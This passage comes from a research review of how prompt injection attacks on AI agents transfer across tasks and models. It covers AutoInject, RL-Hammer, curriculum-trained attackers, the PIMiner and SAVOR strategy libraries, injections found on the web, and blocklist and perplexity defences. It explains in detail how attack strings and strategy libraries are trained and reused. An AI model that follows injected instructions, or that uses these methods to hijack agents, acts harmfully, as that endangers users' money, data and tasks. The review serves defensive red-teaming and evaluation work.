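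Much the same properties predicted success when suffixes were moved from Llama to Qwen as within a single model. For each standard deviation further that a suffix pushed a request away from the refusal direction, the odds of success were about 3.8 times as high. Requests that pointed more strongly towards refusal were harder to break. Together with movement in other directions, these properties explained about 35% of the variation in success, half as much as within Qwen alone.

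In the other direction, no property had a statistically significant effect. Ball and colleagues attribute this to having very few successes, which gave the statistical model little data, so the result isn't evidence that push is unimportant on Llama. The result also gives an attacker little help against a commercial system, because outsiders can't measure push.

### Attacks reused in a public competition

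The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues tested transfer with human-written text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger contest with 22 models and 1.8 million attacks. After the later competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 of its models and two others. Each attack kept its original scenario, so the rerun measured transfer across models but not across tasks.

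Attacks that had worked on a resistant model transferred best. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 fell in between. They succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time.

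These rates look even higher next to how often an attack works twice on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, the organisers report that at least half of the attacks succeeded again when they repeated them. So an attack that had worked on Opus was about as likely to work on a different model as many attacks were to work again on the same model.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The difficulty of the scenarios could also explain part of the pattern. In the main rounds, participants beat Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, which were probably easier to attack on any model. Successful attacks on Qwen came from a wider range of scenarios, including some in which Opus never failed. Comparing attacks only within those 13 scenarios would show how much of the difference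 remains.

Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have inflated the measured transfer. Some of the attacks counted as transferring from Opus may have begun as attacks on a weaker model.

Ball and colleagues used meaningless suffixes instead of readable text, but their results are consistent with the competition's. Meade and colleagues' results seem to conflict with these because suffixes tuned on resistant models transferred poorly, but most of those suffixes had not succeeded against the model they were tuned on. Success against a resistant model seems to predict broad transfer, and merely tuning on one isn't enough.

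Hofer and colleagues cite the competition as evidence of a gap between open and closed models, pointing to 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on no closed model. These 95 are a selection published by the organisers, so they can't be used to calculate a transfer rate. The rerun included 276 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen. The low success rates on the Claude models are better evidence for the gap.

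The rerun also included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better training may explain the lower rate, but so may the choice of attacks. Of the attacks in the rerun, 344 had been selected because they worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had yet tailored attacks to Gemini 3 Pro.

The best evidence for transfer across scenarios is the group of 63 nearly identical texts, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Each text entered the group because it succeeded on one combination of scenario and model, so the original successes covered at most 63 of the 189 possible combinations and don't show that every text worked on all of them. Other groups were broad in only one respect. One with 19 texts also covered nine models but only three scenarios, while another with 11 texts covered eight scenarios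 and five models.

### What an attacker needs for each kind of transfer

Transfer across tasks requires the least from an attacker. The attacker needs access to the target model, knowledge of the agent's tools, and a few representative tasks, which they can invent. Those tasks probably have to come from the right domain if the target is GPT-5, but not if it is a model like Qwen3-4B. Attacking GPT-5 also requires a strong model to write the text. Keeping the user's request secret therefore provides little protection if the attacker can guess what kind of work the agent does.

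An attacker may need only a smaller open model to find a phrase that works on another model in the same family. The attacker can then run the search on their own computer, where the victim can't observe it. This matters most to companies that build products on open models, although phrases don't always transfer within a family, as the failure between the two Llama-2 models shows.

Attack phrases are much harder to transfer to a different model family. Strings from one small model rarely succeed there, and the texts that do transfer widely have usually worked against a resistant model first. Participants in the competition could see the whole conversation, and they needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that tests its agent only with attacks copied from weak open models will therefore underestimate the risk. It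 would learn more from attacks that have already succeeded against the most resistant models available.

An attacker who can't see the user's request and doesn't know which model will read it needs one fixed text that works across both tasks and models. There is little evidence that such texts exist. The widest group in the competition consisted of adapted texts rather than a single fixed one, and the universal strings from Qwen3-4B had a success rate of only 7.7% on the most susceptible commercial model. *Learning to Inject* reports much better transfer between commercial models, using strings from a different kind of search.

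## Attack strings learned from five agent tasks

AutoInject provides the best evidence that one fixed text can work across both tasks and models. Xin Chen, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr presented the attack in *Learning to Inject* at ICML 2026. They tuned short strings on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and then tried them unchanged on other tasks and other commercial models. On GPT-4o-mini, the strings made the agent carry out the attacker's action in almost half of the trials. According to the paper, they used five tasks for tuning, compared with 114 for RL-Hammer, an earlier attack of the same kind.

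AutoInject trains a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write attack strings based on the attacker's goal and the user's task. The software adds each string to a fixed message that states the attacker's command in ordinary language, then plants both in material the agent will read, such as an email. AgentDojo checks whether the agent carried out the command, and the writing model learns from the result. The attacker needs no access to the target model's internal values. As with the triggers that Hofer and colleagues tuned, an attacker can reuse the same string with a different command.

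### Learning from attempts that all fail

The reward for an attack on an agent is 1 if the agent carries out the command and 0 if it does not, and at first it is almost always 0. This is a serious problem for the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which learns by comparing attempts at the same task. The writing model produces a group of strings, and each string receives an advantage:

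$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r_i is the string's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, and σ_r is the standard deviation of the rewards. If one string in ten succeeds, its advantage is 3 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.33, so training makes strings like the successful one more likely. If all ten fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability that a group of K attempts contains both a success and a failure. For a single task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, it is

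$$1-(1-p)^K-p^K$$

With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 65% if p is 10%, but only 1% if p is 0.1%, in which case nearly all the computation is wasted.

Training can also go wrong when successes are rare. In *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the writing model began to copy the few texts that had worked and stopped trying anything else before it had found an attack that worked broadly. *PISmith* counters this by rewarding variety while successes are rare and giving extra weight to each success. Neither measure helps if every attempt fails.

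AutoInject learns from failed strings by comparing each new string with the best one so far. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o-mini, estimates which of the two is more likely to work, and the probability it assigns to the new string becomes part of the reward. If two strings both fail but the judge assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the first gets a higher reward, so training favours strings like it. The comparison counts for less as the search goes on, so the reward depends more on whether the string actually works.

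The idea comes from Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*. They altered an image step by step and asked an open model how confident it was that the image contained a dog. The answers were nearly all 0, 5 or 95 out of 100, too coarse to show a small improvement. When they asked the model to compare two versions of the image, its choices agreed well on average with its internal scores. Most mistakes were missed improvements, which slow a search but don't send it in the wrong direction.

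That experiment used images, and the model was judging its own reaction to them. AutoInject's judge has to predict how a different model will react to a string, which could be much harder. The best evidence that the comparisons help comes from running AutoInject without them. On 144 banking cases, success against GPT-5-nano fell from 36.6% to 25.0%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Success against GPT-4.1-nano, a much easier target, fell only from 97.7% to 95.1%. A larger drop against the harder target is expected, because comparisons should matter most where successes are rare.

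### Many tries at each task

In the main experiment, AutoInject ran a new search for every pair of user task and attacker goal, with up to 260 queries to the agent. Its success rates are therefore for attacks tailored to each pair, not for universal phrases, and they reflect far more tries than a fixed template gets. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, a random search with the same reward and number of queries succeeded in 34.0% of cases, compared with 39.6% for AutoInject and 8% for the best template. Most of AutoInject's lead over the template thus came from repeated tries with feedback, and little came from training the model that writes the attacks.

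Training helped more on GPT-5-nano, where AutoInject succeeded in 11.5% of cases and random search in 4.8%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 58.0% and 34.0%, but the paper gives the same random-search figure for both Gemini models, so one entry may be a copying error.

GPT-5-nano seemed to complete more of the users' tasks under attack (90.2%) than without one (80.4%). Repeated tries probably explain this too, because the measure in *Learning to Inject* can count a task as completed if the agent managed it in any one of many attempts, which is easier than managing it in a single run. The paper attributes the result to its reward, which favoured strings that left the user's task intact. Random search scored even higher on the same model, at 94.0%.

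### The comparison with RL-Hammer

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL-Hammer, which deals with rare rewards by attacking an easy model and a robust one at the same time, with partial credit for beating either. The model that writes the attacks learns on the easy target first, and some of what it learns also works on the robust one. Wen and colleagues trained it on 310 attacker goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only the user's tool and the attacker's tool to choose from. Its attacks succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5.

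On AgentDojo, which gives the agent many more tools, RL-Hammer succeeded against GPT-4o in 51% of cases. That is close to the maximum, because GPT-4o carried out the attacker's commands only 63% of the time even when they came directly from the user.

A trained RL-Hammer model often puts much the same wording around every command. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker could reuse that wording without the model, so this method can also produce universal phrases.

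For the transfer test, Chen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer and AutoInject on banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target. RL-Hammer used 114 tasks and 3,900 queries, while AutoInject used at most 260 queries for each string. The researchers then tested the attacks in two settings. The first kept the attacker's goal the same across all 16 banking tasks. The second used eight pairs of user task and attacker goal, two from each AgentDojo domain. The table gives the success rates.

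| Model attacked | One goal, AutoInject | One goal, RL-Hammer | Eight pairs, AutoInject | Eight pairs, RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | not reported | not reported | 10.0% | 25.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable in both settings. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never worked with the single banking goal but worked in more than half of the trials with mixed pairs, apparently with the same strings. The difference must come from the tasks and goals, so a test with one goal can make a vulnerable model look safe.

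In the mixed test, the strings worked least often on GPT-5-nano, the model used to tune them, and about five times as often on GPT-4o-mini. How vulnerable the target model was evidently mattered more than whether the strings had been tuned on it. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5-nano, but all its successes there came from the two banking pairs, which resembled its training tasks.

Eight pairs are too few for precise estimates. Each method ran with three random seeds (different starting points for the search), so RL-Hammer had only 24 trials per model in the mixed test, and its 4.2% is a single success. The paper reports that most of AutoInject's advantages in this test are statistically significant, which makes it unlikely that they came from lucky searches. But every search used the same eight pairs, and the results could be quite different on another eight.

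The comparison also tests RL-Hammer with little training. Its 3,900 queries amount to about 34 per task, whereas the settings that Wen and colleagues report for InjecAgent imply about 99,000 attempts, or 320 per goal. However, RL-Hammer had the advantage of writing a new injection for each test pair with knowledge of its context, while AutoInject used a fixed string. The result supports AutoInject as the better method for an attacker with few queries, but doesn't show which method would be better with many.

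### What the number five counts

Each AutoInject string came from a single pair of user task and attacker goal. The researchers ran the search three times on each of five pairs, which produced 15 strings, and the table gives their average success. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, all five samples shaped the same phrase.

A single string is therefore learned from one task, compared with 114 for RL-Hammer. This resembles the results for jailbreak suffixes tuned on a single request.

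Finding the strings took more searching than these numbers reflect, because the researchers picked the five source pairs on which AutoInject had been most successful. On GPT-5-nano, AutoInject succeeded on only about 37% of banking pairs, so an attacker would have to try nearly three pairs on average to find one that worked. At 260 queries each, that is up to about 700 queries per working string. If the researchers chose from all 144 banking pairs, the search used up to 37,440 queries, depending on how often it stopped early after a success.

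Two of the five source pairs reappear in the test with one fixed goal. They account for only six of the 240 trials on each model, so they hardly affect the result. None of the eight mixed pairs was a source pair.

### Signs that something is wrong

In the mixed test, the strings disrupted the users' own tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 75.0% of them without an attack but 37.5% with AutoInject's strings. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the attack succeeded most often, the figure fell from 50.0% to 6.7%. A failed task gives the user a reason to check what the agent did, but by then the agent may already have sent the money or the email.

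Utility hardly fell in the test with one banking goal, and on GPT-4o-mini it rose from 37.5% to 42.1%. RL-Hammer's attacks also lowered utility in the mixed test, to 41.7% on GPT-4o-mini, so the damage isn't limited to AutoInject's strings. Still, a company that tracks how often its agent fails at ordinary tasks might notice an attack that works across many settings sooner than one tailored to a single job.

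### How much the string adds

It is unclear how much of the transfer came from the tuned strings, because *Learning to Inject* gives conflicting descriptions of the fixed message used with them. The main text describes a plain command, while an appendix describes a more elaborate message that poses as the user. Without a string, the plain command succeeds 3.2% of the time on GPT-4o-mini across AgentDojo, and the impersonation succeeds 22.9% of the time. If the researchers used the impersonation, it could account for about half of the 45.0% success rate in the transfer test. They did not report how the message performed in that test without a string.

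The paper also describes a family of strings that share an odd token pattern and turned up in many searches. The most successful of them worked on 70 of AgentDojo's 949 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 on GPT-4o-mini and two on GPT-5-nano. If the researchers tried it on every pair, this is the paper's broadest test of a fixed string, and the success rate on Gemini was only 7.4%, far below the 55.8% for the eight mixed pairs. Other strings may have done better.

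The researchers suspect that the pattern came from the writing model's instructions, which included sample attack strings they had obtained from Claude. If so, the search drew on those samples as well as the agent tasks, and the number of source tasks understates the information it started with.

### A model trained to resist

AutoInject also had some success against Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to ignore commands in outside material. It succeeded on seven of 32 difficult pairs (21.88%), though with so few cases its true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 39%. Five of the six fixed templates never succeeded, and the sixth succeeded once (3.12%). These results show that the defence is weaker than fixed templates suggest. But the search targeted each pair separately, as in the main experiment, so they don't show that a universal phrase can beat it.

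RL-Hammer provides stronger evidence of a shared weakness. After training on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign and an undefended model, it succeeded in 99% of InjecAgent cases on the 70-billion version, compared with 1% for the best hand-written prompt. InjecAgent is easier to attack than AgentDojo, but such a high success rate suggests that the larger model had much the same weakness as the smaller one.

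### Training against a series of models

Comparisons and partial credit may not be enough against the newest models. In *Climbing the Hill*, published in September 2026, RL-Hammer and *PISmith* both scored 0% when trained with GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra as the target. Yin, Jin and colleagues solved this with a curriculum that trained one attacker model against increasingly resistant targets, first GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra.

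The attacker needed the intermediate stage on Luna. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, it failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After the Luna stage, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough to learn from, and further training raised its success rate to 18.3%. The curriculum also failed when the researchers began with GPT-4o-mini, because the attacker learned to tell agents to abandon the user's task, which hardly ever worked on Luna. The successful attackers learned to present the harmful action as a step in the user's task.

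The training used only the GitHub tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark that also covers shopping and daily life. On Terra, the attacker succeeded on 29.2% of attempts in the GitHub tasks, 17.9% in daily life and 7.9% in shopping. Without further training, it also succeeded on 10.4% of attempts in AgentDojo, ranging from 3.4% in office work to 57.1% in Slack. The next table shows the same attacker's results on other models across all of AgentDyn.

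| Model attacked | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (used in training) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |

A standard hand-written template scored 0% on every untrained model in the table except Sol, for which the paper gives no figure. The trained attacker therefore transferred much better between model families than the strings that Hofer and colleagues tuned on small open models. But it takes the user's request and the attacker's goal as input and writes a new text for each case, so it transfers a way of writing attacks rather than a fixed string. An attacker who can't see or guess the request would lose part of the advantage.

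*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) independently tested the curriculum-trained attacker on AgentDojo. The attacker broke 84.1% of the scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, with up to 41 attempts at each. On Claude Haiku 5.5, it broke only 5 of 97 scenarios with up to 100 attempts at each, while a fixed template broke 4 with a single attempt. Its successful texts on Qwen were also much alike, with more than 99% claiming some kind of authority and about as many presenting the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task. *AutoPI* did not run AutoInject, partly because AutoInject adds a string to a fixed template and does not write the instruction itself.

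## From single phrases to reusable strategy libraries

The attacker model that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained writes a new text for every case, but its skill is stored in its weights, where nobody can read it. A strategy library keeps the same kind of knowledge in ordinary language. Each entry describes a pattern of attack, the models and tasks where it has worked, and the conditions under which it fails. A language model reads the entries and writes a text to suit the case at hand. People were already reusing patterns by hand, including the participant who submitted 63 versions of one template in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues.

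By 2025, jailbreak research had an automated strategy library, AutoDAN-Turbo. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe it as a system that builds its own collection of jailbreak strategies by exploration and keeps updating it. They argue that prompt injection needs a different kind of library, because a jailbreak strategy depends mainly on the forbidden content the user wants, while an injection has to suit both the user's task and the attacker's. Some earlier injection tools used stored strategies, but people wrote these in advance and the tools did not add to them.

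### How PIMiner works

Wang and colleagues' own system, PIMiner, is a red-teaming tool. It attacks models so that defenders can find weaknesses before real attackers do. Its library starts with only a blank form showing what each entry should record.

For each case, a language model called the router reads a short summary of every entry and picks the few that best match the target model, the user's task and the attacker's goal. If none fits, the attack starts from scratch. A second model, the attacker, reads the chosen entries and writes an injection. PIMiner plants it, runs the target agent and records the result. After a failure, the attacker looks for the likely reason and tries again, for up to ten attempts in total. It also receives a running summary of what has worked on earlier cases with the same benchmark and model.

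Once all the cases are finished, a third model, the digester, updates the library. If a success fits an existing entry, the digester adds it as an example and widens the entry's scope if the task is of a new kind. If a success fits no entry, the digester creates one. After repeated failures, it narrows an entry's scope and adds a note on when not to use it. PIMiner can therefore learn from a run in which every attack fails, which ordinary GRPO training can't do.

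### Forty cases and 1,600 queries

Wang and colleagues built the library from 40 cases, 20 from AgentDojo and 20 from IPIArena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios from the competition. They ran every case against GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With at most ten attempts per case on each model, training took no more than 1,600 queries to the target agents.

They estimate that reinforcement learning often needs tens of thousands, which is consistent with the settings reported for RL-Hammer.

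PIMiner's cost advantage is less clear. The advertised training cost of about $20 covers only queries to the target models and assumes that a Claude subscription covers everything else. Without the subscription, the paper estimates that the attacker, router and digester, which all run on Claude Opus 4.7, would add about $127. Wang and colleagues estimate that the target queries for reinforcement learning cost more than $100 for a model like GPT-5, and training the attacker model costs extra. PIMiner needs far fewer queries, but the model reasoning behind each one costs much more.

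### Results on new cases

The table gives the share of test cases on which at least one of up to ten attempts succeeded. None of these cases was in the training set.

| Model attacked | Used in training? | IPIArena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |

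The Gemini result is the best evidence of transfer across models, because the training included no Gemini model. It did include a model closely related to GPT-5.1. Sonnet was a training target, so its rates show transfer only to new cases. Attacks on Opus succeeded in only one case on each benchmark, although the library contained lessons from two other Claude models. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

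The percentages also rest on few cases. Sonnet's 42.9% on IPIArena is 9 out of 21. The Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the true rates compatible with a small sample, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the measured rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Sonnet's 9 out of 21, the interval is (0.520 ± 0.231) / 1.183, or about 24% to 63%. This overlaps the GPT-5.1 interval of about 41% to 79%, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the two. It does separate both from Opus, whose single success gives an interval of about 1% to 23%.

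Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the formula assumes that test cases are independent. PIMiner carries its running summary from one case to the next, so one lucky discovery early in a run can lead to several successes.

On Sonnet, PIMiner's first attempts succeeded on 6 of the 21 IPIArena cases (28.6%), and further attempts succeeded on only three more. If every case had been equally vulnerable, ten independent attempts at that initial rate would have succeeded on about 97% of them, so the other cases must have been much harder.

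Wang and colleagues compare PIMiner's 28.6% success rate with 1.0% for human attackers in the competition. The comparison favours PIMiner because the human rate includes every exploratory attempt, whereas PIMiner had already done practice runs on Sonnet and was still recording notes during the test.

### How much the library adds

PIMiner did about as well overall as *PISmith*, a reinforcement learning attack by the same four researchers. On AgentDojo, PIMiner succeeded more often than *PISmith* against GPT-5-nano (53% vs. 38%), about as often against GPT-4o-mini (73% vs. 78%), and less often against GPT-4.1-nano (63% vs. 81%). *PISmith* trains a separate attacker for each target, while PIMiner had not trained on GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1-nano. But Claude Opus 4.7 wrote PIMiner's texts, and its writing ability may account for much of PIMiner's success.

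A better test removes the memory but keeps the same model writing the attacks. Wang and colleagues did this on IPIArena with two cheaper attacker models, averaging the results over four targets not used in training. Removing both the library and the running summary lowered success by 19.8 percentage points when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks and by 17.8 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Removing only the library lowered success by less with both attackers, because the running summary still helped.

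The library also helped attacker models that had no part in writing it. Wang and colleagues added it to PAIR, an older method in which an attacker model revises its text after each failure. With Gemini 2.5 Flash attacking GPT-4o-mini, success on IPIArena rose from 3 of 21 cases (14%) to 11 (52%). They also report improvements with a range of other attacker models. GPT-4o-mini was the most vulnerable of their nine targets on this benchmark, so the gain against a resistant model could be much smaller.

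Hofer and colleagues found that universal phrases written by a weak attacker model generalised poorly. A library written by a strong model seems to make up for some of that weakness. Because the library is only a set of text files, anyone who obtains a copy gets this help without paying for the training.

### One attempt with no feedback

During a test, PIMiner receives the target agent's final output and the result of each attack. An attacker who hides text in a web page usually gets neither, and may have only one chance. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVOR, a system designed for this situation.

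SAVOR does all its learning before testing. It looks for what successful attacks have in common and why others failed, then groups these lessons by the agent's role and the subject of the attacker's goal. For each group, it drafts three sets of advice: one from the successes, one from the failures, and one from both. It tries them on separate validation cases, merges the best set into its memory, and then freezes the memory. For each test case, a language model reads the relevant advice and writes one attack text, which the agent reads once.

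Hou and colleagues tested SAVOR on Agent Security Bench, whose tools return prepared outputs, and on their own benchmark, OpenClaw-IPI, whose tools really run. The table compares SAVOR with the hand-written "combined" attack, with success averaged over two defences that change the prompt.

| Model attacked | Agent Security Bench, SAVOR | Agent Security Bench, hand-written | OpenClaw-IPI, SAVOR | OpenClaw-IPI, hand-written |
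|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.3% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 57.8% | 28.3% | 60.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.5% | 47.0% | 49.2% | 38.3% |

Hou and colleagues attribute average gains of 23.1 points on the first benchmark and 28.6 on the second to strategy learning. These figures are SAVOR's average leads over the hand-written attack, so they also include the benefit of having a model tailor the text to each case. SAVOR led the best rival method in each setting by only 2.5 to 11.8 points. That lead is more impressive because two of the rivals had five attempts per case. However, every figure comes from a single run, and Hou and colleagues advise treating the narrowest leads as ties.

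Both benchmarks have weaknesses. Agent Security Bench repeats the injected text in several places and makes the attacker's tool available at every stage, which inflates the attack success rate. OpenClaw-IPI checks what the agent did, but its 60 test cases combine 20 user tasks with only three families of attacker goals.

SAVOR trained on 1,600 cases for Agent Security Bench and 480 for OpenClaw-IPI, so it is not an example of learning from few samples. Four further rounds of learning on Agent Security Bench did not steadily improve it. Success on the training cases stayed between 74.1% and 76.9%, while more than a fifth of the cases changed from success to failure or back between consecutive rounds.

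Advice learned against one defence partly transferred to the other. On Agent Security Bench, the transferred advice succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 76.0% for advice learned directly against the defence being tested. On OpenClaw-IPI, the rates were 68.3% and 83.3%. Hou and colleagues write that the transferred advice beat the best rival on both benchmarks, but their table shows a tie at 68.3% on OpenClaw-IPI.

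### Which methods use a fixed phrase

Success rates for strategy libraries can't stand in for success rates of universal phrases, because the agent reads a different text in each case.

| Method | What the attacker keeps | What the agent reads | Feedback during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases tuned by Liu and colleagues | One text | The same text every time | None |
| AutoInject strings in the transfer test | One string | The same string around a new command | None |
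| SAVOR | Frozen advice | A new text for each case | None |
| PIMiner | A library it can update | A new text for each attempt | After every attempt |

Of the four, only PIMiner still adapts to its target during the attack. Both PIMiner and SAVOR read the user's instruction before writing, so neither result applies directly to an attacker who has to plant one text for readers whose requests are unknown. Such an attacker could use a library to write one text meant for many tasks, much as Hofer and colleagues did with TAP, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues tested this.

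### Reuse outside the laboratory

People copy injected text on the real web, though most of the examples researchers have found are crude. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and data from two services that scan internet servers. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). The injections followed 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of cases.

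Much of this repetition comes from single sites. Of the ten most common templates, four appeared on only one host each, and only two appeared on more than 15. One of those two appeared on 1,018 hosts, half the total, with almost exactly one copy per host. This regularity suggests a shared server setting or a copied snippet, but Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination.

The injections are often defensive. Site operators placed 78% of them on their own pages, many to keep AI programs from copying content or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 injections were meant to extract secrets or system prompts.

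Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that each contained one of 100 injections, with every page presented in four formats. The models followed the injected text in only 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given the page as plain text, and was 0.6% overall for commercial models. These trials tested only summaries, so they don't show how often an agent with tools would act on an injection.

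The search method also limits what the study can show about reuse. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known wordings, so they found familiar templates but missed strings of odd tokens and injections disguised as ordinary content. A tuned universal phrase could circulate without appearing in their data.

Hidden instructions in scientific manuscripts are a clearer case of exact copying. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists seven papers that contained the same hidden instruction to AI reviewers and three others that shared a different one. The wording was short and anyone could copy it, so no search algorithm was needed. The list doesn't show whether these instructions changed any real reviews.

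Companies have also spread injections through ready-made tools. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button also told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's researchers attribute the rapid spread partly to free tools that generate these buttons. Such tools are the closest real-world counterpart to a shared strategy library, because a company can adapt the prompt by inserting its own name. Unlike PIMiner, they don't record which wording works on which model.

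Reports disagree on whether criminals share such tools. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written by Sewani for the security company Forcepoint, describes ten live cases, including attempts to trigger payments and delete files. Sewani concludes that shared templates point to organised tooling, but he bases this mainly on one case and doesn't identify other sites with the same text. Another of his cases, a hidden instruction sending people to the site's own address, closely resembles a template that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times, all on a single host.

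Google reached a more cautious conclusion after scanning several versions of the same web archive. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced attacks that security researchers published in 2025. The scan left out most social media and, like the study by Khodayari and colleagues, began with known wordings. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

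None of these reports documents an attacker using a machine-tuned universal phrase or a library like PIMiner's. They show that people reuse injections when copying is easy, and the laboratory results show that much stronger attacks could be available to copy.

### A library as test material

Defenders can use a strategy library as a set of repeatable tests. When a developer changes a model, a system prompt or a tool, testers can have an attacker model write new texts from the same entries and see whether old weaknesses return. The library's notes also help explain a failure, because they record which kinds of task and model a strategy has worked on before. Wang and colleagues also suggest using successful attacks as training data for defences. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar practice, in which the company feeds lessons from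 automated attacks, including a version of TAP, into its red-team framework.

A tester who wants to know whether a defence generalises should keep some strategies out of its development. If developers train a detector on examples of every strategy, testing it on new wordings of those strategies shows only whether it recognises familiar patterns.

The number of tests also limits what a clean result can prove. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty failed attacks are consistent with a rate of up to about 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. Variations on one strategy provide less evidence than independent attacks, so testers need more of them. A fixed library also becomes outdated as models change, so testers need to both replay what worked before and let the attacker adapt to the current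 defence.

Sharing a library also helps attackers. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, PIMiner's library more than tripled the success of Gemini 2.5 Flash as an attacker. They defend releasing their code partly on the grounds that the library's strategies derive from techniques already in the public literature, but the experiment shows that collecting and organising those techniques makes them more useful to an attacker. A developer could get most of the defensive benefit by sharing the full entries only with vetted testers and publishing the success rates and the kinds of task affected.

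## Detecting known phrases and training models to resist them

Reusing a phrase takes less effort than creating a new one for each attack, but it also gives defenders repeated chances to recognise the text. The simplest way to catch it is a blocklist: software compares every incoming document with a list of known attack texts. The check takes almost no computation, and false alarms are rare because a long string of unrelated word fragments is very unlikely to appear in a legitimate email.

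A blocklist only stops phrases that defenders already know about, but it can take away the attacker's cost advantage. In the earlier example with invented costs, a reusable phrase cost $1,500 to find and succeeded 10% of the time, while single-use attacks cost $200 per success. If defenders share the phrase and block it after 50 exposures, the attacker gets about five successes at $300 each, which is more than single-use attacks would have cost. A blocklist that takes weeks to update could allow thousands of exposures before it blocks the phrase.

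Exact matching misses an attack phrase once its wording changes even slightly, though software can ignore differences in spacing and capital letters. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the 63 nearly identical texts from one participant would each have needed a separate entry in the list of known phrases. Attacks from a strategy library like PIMiner's are even harder to block this way, because the attacker model writes a new text for every attempt.

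### Filters for improbable text

A perplexity filter needs no list of known attacks. It uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is, and it rejects text that is too improbable. For a text of T tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

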